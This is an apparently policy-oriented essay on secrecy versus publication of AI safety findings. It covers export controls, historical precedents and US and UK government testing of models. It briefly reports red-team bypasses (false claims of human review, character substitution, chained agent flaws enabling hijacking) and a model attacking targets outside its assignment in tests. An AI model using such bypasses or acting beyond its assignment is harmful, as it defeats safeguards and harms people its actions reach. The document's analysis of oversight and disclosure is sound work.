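In June 2026 a researcher at Amazon found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive told the government. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to get an export licence before giving any "foreign person", wherever located, access to Fable 5 or its sister model Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* quotes the letter, which explicitly covered deemed exports.

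Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned off both models for all customers. The order also covered the company's foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Two weeks later Lutnick exempted those employees and some trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

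A safety finding set off this episode, but Commerce restricted the models, not the finding. Anthropic was still able to explain publicly that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The order probably obstructed safety research more than it protected it. Its wording covered the British staff of UK AISI, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

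Lawyers doubt that Commerce had the authority it claimed. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, points out that BIS had previously treated remote access to software as outside export control. BIS had also never controlled an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

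A letter about an unpublished alignment method would avoid the argument over remote access, because written instructions are much closer to what the regulations mean by "technology". BIS would still have to show that the method is needed to develop, produce or use a specific product or piece of software under its jurisdiction. Officials may be willing to try. In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, threatened to use export controls against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

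### How a duty to publish would conflict with these laws

If each of these laws did apply to the team's result, the restrictions would differ considerably:

| Legal route | Who could read the result | The three non-citizens | When the company could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | People with a clearance and a need to know | Normally none of them | After declassification, usually within 10 or at most 25 years |
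| Restricted Data | People with the right clearance and a need to know | Normally none of them | Only if the government removes it from the category |
| Patent secrecy order | People whom the order permits | Depends on the order | When the order ends, which could take decades |
| Export control | Any American citizen or permanent resident, and others with a licence where necessary | The Indian could read it, but the others might need licences | At any time under the current rules |

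A publication mandate would need an exception for anything the government had lawfully made secret. Federal secrecy law would override a state mandate that lacked one, and California's SB 53 already lets developers redact information to protect national security.

The deadlines for publication and classification could also conflict. Under Executive Order 13526, a contractor that thinks it has produced something sensitive must protect it and send it to the appropriate agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A law that gave the contractor two weeks to publish would force it to decide whether to publish before the agency had to answer.

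A company might also want time to apply for a patent. American law allows an inventor to apply up to a year after publishing, but in many other countries an inventor who publishes first loses the right to a patent. A mandate could prevent that loss by allowing a short delay.

Export control would lose most of its effect once the company had published its method, because BIS could no longer require a licence to share it. It is less clear whether the work would be exempt before publication. The research exclusion applies only if the team is free to publish without restriction. BIS accepts a brief review to protect patent rights, or a review to protect confidential information that a sponsor has supplied, but it doesn't mention a general review by the researchers' own employer for trade secrets. If a mandate let companies redact whatever they considered commercially sensitive, the work might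 therefore be open to export control until the day of publication, and the redacted passages would remain open to it afterwards.

Congress could prevent this by exempting export-controlled knowledge from the mandate. But the commerce secretary imposed the June order with a single letter, so such an exemption would let one official cancel the duty to publish a particular finding.

### Can the government stop a company from publishing?

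Defeating a publication mandate wouldn't keep safety findings secret, because companies could still publish them voluntarily. To prevent that, the government would have to restrain speech in advance, which the First Amendment makes very difficult.

In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from printing parts of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three, saying that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. Two justices in the majority wrote that they could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

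A case from 1979 is closer to the example because it concerned a private person's own research. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its writer had worked this out without access to classified documents. The government invoked the Atomic Energy Act, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the article. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. Two appeals courts later treated encryption code as speech in challenges to export controls, though one withdrew its ruling.

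The method for detecting deception is far less dangerous than a hydrogen bomb. It might help a Chinese developer over the following months, but the harm would be neither immediate nor certain, and the method might also protect Americans. A judge would be more likely to block a paper that explained how to make a widely used AI agent attack power stations if no fix was available.

The government has more power over people who have agreed to restrictions. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about Vietnam in 1977 without submitting it for the review he had promised. The book contained no classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his profits. The government's most dependable way to keep a safety finding secret is therefore to pay for the research or persuade the company to sign an agreement. The partnerships in the June memorandum could become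 a way to do this, but companies that wanted to publish could decline to join.

### Who could work on restricted research?

Secrecy would also leave fewer people able to do safety research. Clearances normally go only to American citizens, and a high-level one can take many months to obtain. In the example, classification would exclude three of the ten people who made the discovery, including a permanent resident who could stay under export control.

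Probably few alignment researchers hold security clearances and many are foreign nationals, though no public count exists of either group. MacroPolo, a think tank in Chicago, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. These figures cover AI research in general, and some of the researchers who took their first degree in China will have since become American citizens.

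People whom the United States excludes may take their knowledge elsewhere. Donovan cites Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The United States deported him to China in the 1950s on suspicion of Communist sympathies, and he went on to build China's missile programme.

Citizenship is also a poor guide to who will betray a secret. In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, for allegedly hiding an audio recorder in a conference room at the company. He is a Saudi citizen but a lawful permanent resident of the United States, so deemed-export rules would not have prevented him from seeing controlled technology. The individual vetting that Khawam and Schnabel recommend would have been more likely to catch him, though if the allegations are true he might have passed that too.

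Restricting the findings would also mean that fewer people could check them. Only cleared reviewers could look for errors in a classified interpretability paper, and few of them would know the subject. Small companies and universities often can't afford to vet everyone who would need access, as Donovan notes, so they might not learn of a method that would make their own models safer. Foreign partners such as UK AISI would need permission from the American government to read the research.

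Aschenbrenner answers some of these objections. He estimates that only a few dozen people at a company really need the details of a given breakthrough, even if more need the general idea, so vetting and monitoring them is manageable. He accepts that strict security might slow American research by 10%, but prefers that to China stealing all of it. He argues that no company will accept this slowdown while its competitors avoid it, so the government has to require strict security of all of them.

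He also thinks secrecy would make AI safer because a long lead leaves time to pause for safety work, as Bostrom also argued. This is a strong argument for keeping capability breakthroughs secret, but a weaker one for alignment findings, because the pause would achieve less if researchers at different companies couldn't see one another's work.

Aschenbrenner argues that secrecy can work, citing trading firms that keep their methods private even though a competitor could learn them in an hour's conversation. But a trading firm soon learns from its losses when a secret method has stopped working, while a flaw in a secret safety method could stay hidden for much longer.

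## What happened when other fields restricted sensitive research?

Nuclear physicists, cryptographers and influenza researchers have all had to choose whether to keep a finding from an enemy, and the outcome in each case is now fairly well documented. These cases are a better guide to what happens when researchers or governments try to do this than trading firms, which hide their methods to make money.

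### Fission papers and the bomb project

In early 1939, soon after chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard feared that each split would release enough neutrons to split more atoms, which would make a bomb possible. He asked physicists in New York and Paris not to publish measurements of those neutrons. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, and in April reported in Nature that each split released three or four neutrons. Within days, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about a possible new explosive.

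Self-censorship worked better from 1940, when American physicists set up a committee to review uranium papers before publication. Authors usually agreed to wait, and some papers came out only after the war. It helped that few people worked on fission, that they published in a handful of journals, and that most of them feared Hitler.

In 1940 Szilard and Enrico Fermi found that very pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish. Withholding this result may have mattered a great deal. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested less pure graphite and found that it absorbed too many neutrons, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water from Norway instead. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy contributed to this choice, because another German physicist had noticed the impurities and the army may have thought that purer graphite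 cost too much.

The halt in publication also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Soviet spies had already reported this.

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, had far stricter security than any AI company has today. The Army censored mail, vetted staff and told most workers only what their own jobs required. Even so, the Army's official history records more than 1,500 cases in which project information reached unauthorised people, many involving careless talk. The Army missed the most damaging leaks. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, separately gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and Fuchs confessed only in 1950. The first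 Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American design. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

Secrecy also put the project's own workers in danger. Staff at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, didn't know that enriched uranium dissolved in water can start a chain reaction more easily than dry uranium, and a visiting physicist found them storing it unsafely. Los Alamos sent Richard Feynman to help. By his own account, he told the Army he couldn't take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff learned how the process worked, and the Army gave way.

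Fission research resembles AI capability research more than AI safety research, because knowing how to build a bomb does little to protect anyone from one, unlike knowing how to store uranium, which protects everyone who handles it. After the Second World War, Congress kept most of the bomb research secret, but the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published its wartime work on microwave radar. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* (1982), publishing the radar work brought enormous benefits to universities and industry, including in the Soviet Union.

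### Cryptography

Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography in the United States. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer warned the engineering society that published Hellman's work about papers and talks on cryptography, which he said could violate arms export law. A Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

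Hellman went ahead with a conference talk that October. The university's lawyer thought a long court case would be harder on a student than on a professor, so Hellman presented his two students' work for them while they stood beside him on stage.

The NSA struggled to identify dangerous research in advance. It reviewed grant proposals for the National Science Foundation and approved one from Ronald Rivest of MIT, who used the money to develop RSA, an encryption system that became central to internet security. The proposal was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat", according to an internal NSA history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014). When Hellman asked the agency's staff which topics he should avoid, they wouldn't tell him.

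Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, first wanted a law restricting cryptography research, but it had no chance in Congress. He then accepted a voluntary scheme. Researchers could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal, and the agency would suggest changes and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, but was free to ignore its advice too. By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers, according to Wallerstein. Only two had worried the agency, and it settled both cases with the authors.

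Accounts differ on how long the scheme lasted. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting harm to research. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" after about a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied. Either way, the scheme placed little burden on research, but it probably didn't keep much secret.

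The NSA kept one important finding, a kind of safety finding, secret for years. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and companies used to protect their data. IBM's engineers discovered an attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, that works out the key by encrypting pairs of messages with small, known differences and comparing the results. They strengthened DES against it. After talking to the NSA, which already knew about the attack, they kept their reasons private because explaining them would have shown others how to break many foreign ciphers.

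Two Israeli researchers published the attack in 1990. DES resisted it well, but a Japanese cipher from 1987 was very vulnerable. Secrecy had protected DES users but left users of other ciphers exposed. It had also fed suspicion that the NSA had hidden a weakness in DES. The suspicion had some basis, since the agency had pressed IBM for shorter keys, asking for 48 bits and getting 56. In 1998 a civil-liberties group built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The same machine would have found a 48-bit key in minutes, because there are 256 times fewer of them.

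In the 1990s the government concentrated on exports. American companies generally needed an arms-export licence to sell encryption software abroad if its keys were longer than 40 bits, so many sold a weaker version there. Foley (2019) points out in *Regulating Contested Reality* that foreign companies could build stronger products from published American research. In 2015, after the rule had ended, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites, including American ones, into using the old, weak export keys.

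Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. The State Department had told him that he needed a licence to publish the program and a set of instructions in English. At first, it also required a licence for an academic paper on the method. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three judges held that the licensing rules for such programs violated the First Amendment, partly because officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason. But the court withdrew that ruling when it agreed to rehear the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 a judge decided that Bernstein lacked standing to sue. The litigation therefore left no binding appeals ruling on whether the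 government could have kept the rules.

Open research made civilian systems much safer. British government mathematicians had invented methods like Diffie's and Rivest's a few years earlier, but kept them secret until 1997, so banks and shoppers did not benefit from their work. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the Clipper chip, a telephone-encryption device built around a secret NSA algorithm. The government chose the successor to DES through an open contest in which cryptographers from around the world attacked one another's designs, and the NSA later approved the winner for top-secret information.

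The intelligence agencies' losses are harder to assess. Inman told Stanford Magazine that the damage was less than he had feared because foreign users adopted encryption much more slowly than he expected. He also said that if he faced the decision again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could make good encryption available. His account is more credible because he had argued for restricting the research. But he left government in 1982, and later losses are mostly secret. Encryption is now standard on smartphones, and the FBI has complained for years that it can't read suspects' messages.

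Cryptography is a closer parallel to AI safety than nuclear physics is, because businesses needed the research and much of it was defensive. The argument for secrecy was stronger for cryptography in one respect, because when a foreign government adopts a good cipher, American agencies can immediately read less of its traffic, whereas a better-behaved Chinese chatbot does not directly harm the United States. However, the NSA benefited from the slow adoption of ciphers, while Chinese AI companies have adopted published training methods quickly.

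### The Corson report and NSDD-189

These disputes, and wider fears about Soviet acquisition of American technology, led the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation to sponsor a study. Its chairman was Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. In the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), his panel found that the Soviet Union had obtained a lot of American technology, but very little of it through universities and open science. The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all of these conditions:

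- It was developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application.
- It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- It would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

If a technology met all four conditions but did not justify classification, the panel would have let the government exclude citizens of certain countries from the project and given it 60 days to request changes to a paper. The university would still have decided whether to publish. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy. It wanted the United States to stay ahead by doing better research.

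Most alignment methods would fail at least one of these tests. Inoculation prompting, which means telling a model during training that it is allowed to cheat, passes the first test and perhaps the second. Its military benefit is doubtful, and people in many other countries besides the United States do this kind of research. An unpublished finding about a developer's most advanced internal model might pass the fourth test, because nobody else could study that model.

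The panel was also optimistic partly because it doubted that the Soviet Union could turn American science into military equipment quickly. China has strong AI companies and large computing clusters, so American officials can be less confident that it will be slow to use published American research.

President Reagan adopted much of the panel's approach in 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive covered federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. An agency that thought a project too sensitive to publish had to classify it, preferably before awarding the money. It could not restrict publication of unclassified work "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

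That exception allowed for export controls, which are based on statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that the administration had left itself a loophole. The directive also excludes proprietary research, so it gives little protection to unpublished work that a frontier developer funds itself. The directive is still a useful model because it requires officials to justify secrecy through a formal decision instead of pressuring researchers informally.

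### Two papers on bird flu

NSDD-189 gave the government few options between classifying research and letting scientists publish it. In 2011 the government wanted a middle option for the work of two groups with American funding. The groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another.

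The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both papers before publication. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to leave out the experimental details. The Scientist reported that board members feared terrorists could use the full papers. They also worried that more laboratories would start working with such viruses and that one might escape.

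But if public-health laboratories knew which mutations helped the virus spread, they could look for them in infected birds and people. The board therefore wanted the government to share the omitted information privately with those who needed it.

Nobody found a workable way to share the details only with people who qualified to see them. In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened a group of mostly influenza experts, who could not agree on who would hold the details or who would qualify. They concluded that the laws of many countries made it too hard to set up a system quickly. In the United States, freedom-of-information law might force an agency to release unclassified details, and export controls might apply to the details because they were unpublished.

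At the end of March the board considered revised papers and changed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, according to SEJ's *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies*. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) reports that the board still asked Fouchier to clarify some points and leave out some extra information he had given it. The revised text made clear, for instance, that the ferrets infected through the air had not died.

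One member, Michael Osterholm, attacked the meeting in a leaked letter, CTV News reported. He believed officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they wanted. Both papers appeared within three months, although the Dutch government first made Fouchier apply for an export licence.

A companion study found that two of Fouchier's five mutations were already common in H5N1 viruses, which supported the argument that laboratories should watch for the other three. There is no public evidence that anyone has used either paper to make a weapon. That doesn't prove the board's first decision wrong, because the attack it feared was unlikely in any particular year.

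Defenders and attackers want the same details about the mutations, just as they do about a working method for getting round an AI model's safeguards. But a developer can often repair a model on its own servers within days, while a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute. The case for withholding details is therefore stronger for a dangerous virus than for a weakness that a developer can fix.

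### Which lessons carry over?

Governments need a channel for restricted sharing before an urgent paper requires one. The H5N1 board reviewed finished manuscripts while two journals waited, and its preferred solution depended on a restricted-sharing system that did not exist. A law requiring AI developers to disclose findings would repeatedly produce similar cases, some of them more urgent.

Expert review can also work if there isn't too much to read. Wallerstein attributed the success of the NSA's scheme to special features of cryptography, which had only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also understood the subject as well as the researchers did. AI safety is a much bigger field, but a mandate that covered only reports from the largest developers would produce far fewer documents, so CAISI or a similar body might be able to review them.

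Secrecy has also worked at times. Differential cryptanalysis stayed out of the open literature for about 16 years, and the British inventions stayed secret for more than 20. Other successes may still be unknown outside government, which would make secrecy look less effective than it is. Small groups with security clearances kept the two known secrets at a time when few outsiders worked on the subject. Even so, academics independently found the British methods within about four years.

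In each of these cases, secrecy also kept the finding from people who needed it to guard against the danger. IBM could protect its own customers without explaining the attack, just as an AI developer can quietly fix its own model, but other designers kept making the same mistake. When the same finding could help people either prevent harm or cause it, withholding it makes most sense if a few people can fix the problem for everyone, and much less if every developer, or every worker at a uranium plant, has to know about the danger to avoid it.

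In all these cases, governments were also trying to stop authors who wanted to publish, whereas a mandate would compel companies that might prefer not to. Researchers who want to publish have a reason to play down the danger. Hellman later admitted that during the dispute he had listened to his ego instead of working out what was right, although he still thought most of his decisions had been correct. A company under a mandate would have the opposite bias. It could exaggerate the danger to protect a commercial secret, or write a report too vague to use. While the NSA's reviewers had to check whether an author was underestimating a risk, reviewers of a company's request for secrecy would mostly have to check whether the risk was real.

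## What has non-public government testing of AI models shown?

The US government tests American AI models before release and now publishes almost none of its findings. This is close to what opponents of a publication mandate would prefer, because it lets officials learn about the risks without, in principle, informing rival states. Outsiders know only the few results that the testers or developers have released.

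### How CAISI tests models

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In May 2026 it renegotiated both and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements are voluntary and cover testing models before and after release.

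By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that developers also supply versions with weaker safeguards and that the new agreements allow testing in classified environments. Testers can use the versions with weaker safeguards to measure what a model can do even if the public version would refuse. In a classified environment, they can ask weapons questions that the government would not show to a company.

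CAISI has published only a few of these evaluations, but developers have described some of the others. Testers got past Anthropic's safeguards by claiming that a person had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed the weaknesses, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). OpenAI disclosed in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a hijacking technique. The attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

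Both companies learned of the weaknesses privately, fixed them and then told the public. This let other developers check their own systems, which cipher designers could not do while IBM kept secret the attack it had found.

### The June order and the halt in publication

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs officials to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

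The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order says that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Another part sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies find software flaws and distribute repairs. The clearinghouse handles flaws in ordinary software, not findings about AI safety, but it is the kind of restricted channel that health officials lacked during the bird flu dispute.

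A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. Hindustan Times reprinted the story as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued testing models and working with other agencies.

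Later accounts support the report. On 26 June Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in the autumn that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The government had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The order's deadline for the new testing process was 1 August, so the halt seems to have continued after the reason first reported for it had passed.

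CAISI has made at least one recent result public. In July, it and UK AISI released a preliminary evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quotes the evaluation in a letter to the commerce secretary. The claim that CAISI's results now stay inside government therefore seems right for American models but too strong for Chinese ones.

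None of these accounts mentions a CAISI report that helped an attacker or a foreign state. The Journal's sources described a struggle over authority, in which some officials believed Cairncross wanted more control over testing and others complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. The halt is weak evidence that anyone had found the reports dangerous.

### A framework the public cannot read

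A White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework was complete by the deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August officials discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Forlini (2026) reported the same day that the White House had no plans to publish it. According to Fortune (2026), the public and much of the industry did not know the threshold, the models covered or the list of trusted partners. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even say that one took place (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

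Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for it on 1 September. The first 132 pages it received were almost entirely redacted, as Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, showed with screenshots. On 30 October the government refused to release any part of 30 further records, which it listed in an index. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes them:

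| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged government advice |
| Draft executive order, which the government cites as covering the framework's legal authority | 7 | Privileged government advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have early access | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential commercial information |

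The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It can classify the framework, unlike a company's own discovery, because it wrote the document. It withheld the record on legal authority only as privileged advice, not on national security grounds. The names of the trusted partners are partly a commercial secret, since they come from customer lists that the companies supplied. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

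### How much of the secrecy is justified?

The security argument for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. Developers who saw them could train models to pass, and a realistic cyber test might reveal how the NSA attacks or defends networks. Some results may be sensitive too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the government may want to keep rivals uncertain about the most advanced capabilities for a while, so that policymakers have time to respond. But it also sees strong reasons to publish even fairly sensitive information, because secrecy prevents people outside government from responding and can make other countries suspicious.

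These reasons hardly apply to the names of participating companies or a general description of how the government judges a model. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies, said the public can't scrutinise the quality or relevance of the benchmarks or see who is shaping the framework.

Non-public testing also makes mistakes harder to find. The NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, and nobody outside checks the work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The paper proposes that the tests be assessed by federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. It also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, publish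 the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Both changes would leave the test questions secret.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the phrase "as appropriate" could also leave developers with little insight into how officials evaluated their models, and that developers have few ways to contest a designation. A secret test makes a model safer only if the government tells the developer what it found, so that the developer can fix any weaknesses.

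Critics also doubt that the framework is voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products, without any law authorizing it to do so. The order expressly disclaims a licensing power, but the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to switch off two models with a single letter in June. Other developers may have concluded that refusing a request was risky.

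A Semafor columnist replied that the secrecy matters less than it seems because there is little to hide yet. The columnist argued that nobody knows how to certify a large language model as safe, and that private companies know more about the subject than the government does. On this view, the framework mainly gives officials an early look at new models, and they would want to keep what they learn about cyberattacks private anyway.

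The framework's length gives this some support, since a seven-page document probably contains few technical details. But that would also make publishing it less likely to cause grave damage. Outside criticism would be most useful now, while officials are still working out how to test models.

### What Britain publishes

UK AISI tests models from the same American companies and publishes more of what it finds. In May 2024 it reported that five leading models were all highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. It withheld the models' names and kept its expert-written questions on chemistry and biology private.

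Later that year it published joint reports with its American counterpart that named the models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both of which the two institutes had tested before release. The institutes reported that American testers had used public jailbreaks to get past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases, and that o1 had solved 45% of the American testers' cyber challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model they had tried. A competitor could learn from these reports roughly what it could already find out by paying for access, since both models were on sale before the reports appeared.

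Both governments examined GPT-6 Astra, which allows a more direct comparison. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that UK AISI had tested the model before release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment through software they relied on, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The public knows little about the American review beyond the fact that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "productive".

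The Astra result is a serious warning for anyone planning to give such a model access to a company's network, but it is of very little use to an attacker. No public report has linked a cyberattack or a Chinese advance to anything UK AISI has published. This is modest evidence that its publications have done no harm, because a foreign intelligence service would not announce that it had found a report useful, and UK AISI had already left out the most dangerous material. It does suggest that a government can publish test results without releasing the tests.

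Publication could also lead developers to stop cooperating. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not give UK AISI access to their new models. For Anthropic it would be the second refusal in a month. The reports don't show that the companies objected to publication, but UK AISI relies on voluntary access, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. A legal duty to publish would remove some of that pressure. Funding also explains part of the difference between the US and the UK, since CAISI's $10 million a year is about an eighth of what UK AISI receives.

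### More about Chinese models than American ones

Since CAISI was renamed in 2025, its best-known public evaluations have all been of Chinese models, including GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and several DeepSeek models. American models appear in them mostly as the safer comparison. Budd approved of this work because it helps businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms".

Some of the imbalance has an innocent explanation. Anyone can download and test an open-weight Chinese model, while American companies give CAISI access to their unreleased models under agreements that protect trade secrets. A flaw in a Chinese model is also less sensitive for the US government than one in a model its own agencies use.

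Even so, a reader who sees only the Chinese results may conclude that American models are safe, but the evidence shows only that they did better than the Chinese models on the published tests. The halt has apparently narrowed the reports on Chinese models as well. Khanna complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in those models, although it was supposed to publish such evaluations where appropriate under the administration's own AI plan.

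CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 also counts against the national-security objection. It identified the kinds of hacking request that the model failed to refuse, and Z.ai can use that information to improve the next version. An American agency thus gave safety findings to a Chinese developer, presumably because officials thought that warning American users mattered more than withholding this help. If they were right, a general rule against publishing anything that helps a Chinese developer make safer models would be too broad.

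### AI Forge

Security agencies also fund safety research that is conducted openly. AI Forge, a programme run by DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency), the National Science Foundation and CAISI, will fund university teams and give them access to frontier models and large amounts of computing. DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge*, lists 15 research problems in interpretability, robustness and control (keeping an AI system within the limits its operators set). Eight frontier developers and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped choose the problems at a workshop in January 2026.

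DARPA wants ways to trace why an agent failed after a long series of steps when nobody can look inside the model, and to stop an agent that works with both secret and unclassified data from leaking one into the other. It also wants tests that a model can't pass by recognising that it is being tested. According to the guide, armed forces need such methods before they can rely on AI in life-or-death situations. This supports the worry that published interpretability research could also help a rival's military.

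A rival can learn from the guide which problems the Pentagon thinks nobody has solved. DARPA evidently considers that risk acceptable for research questions, since it cleared the whole guide for unlimited public release.

The guide also bears on capability spillover. It says private companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff. If so, most of the results should add little to the products that companies compete to sell. Work on securing models that keep learning after deployment is an exception, because developers have wanted such models for years and a safe way to build them would also be a capability advance.

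It is less clear whether the teams will be free to publish, because the guide sets no publication terms. DARPA usually decides project by project whether university work counts as fundamental research. Teams whose work qualifies can normally publish as they like, in keeping with Reagan's 1985 directive, while the others need DARPA's approval before releasing anything. The terms of the first AI Forge awards will therefore show which safety research the Pentagon will let anyone read and which it wants to keep from rivals.

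## Is national security used to avoid accountability?

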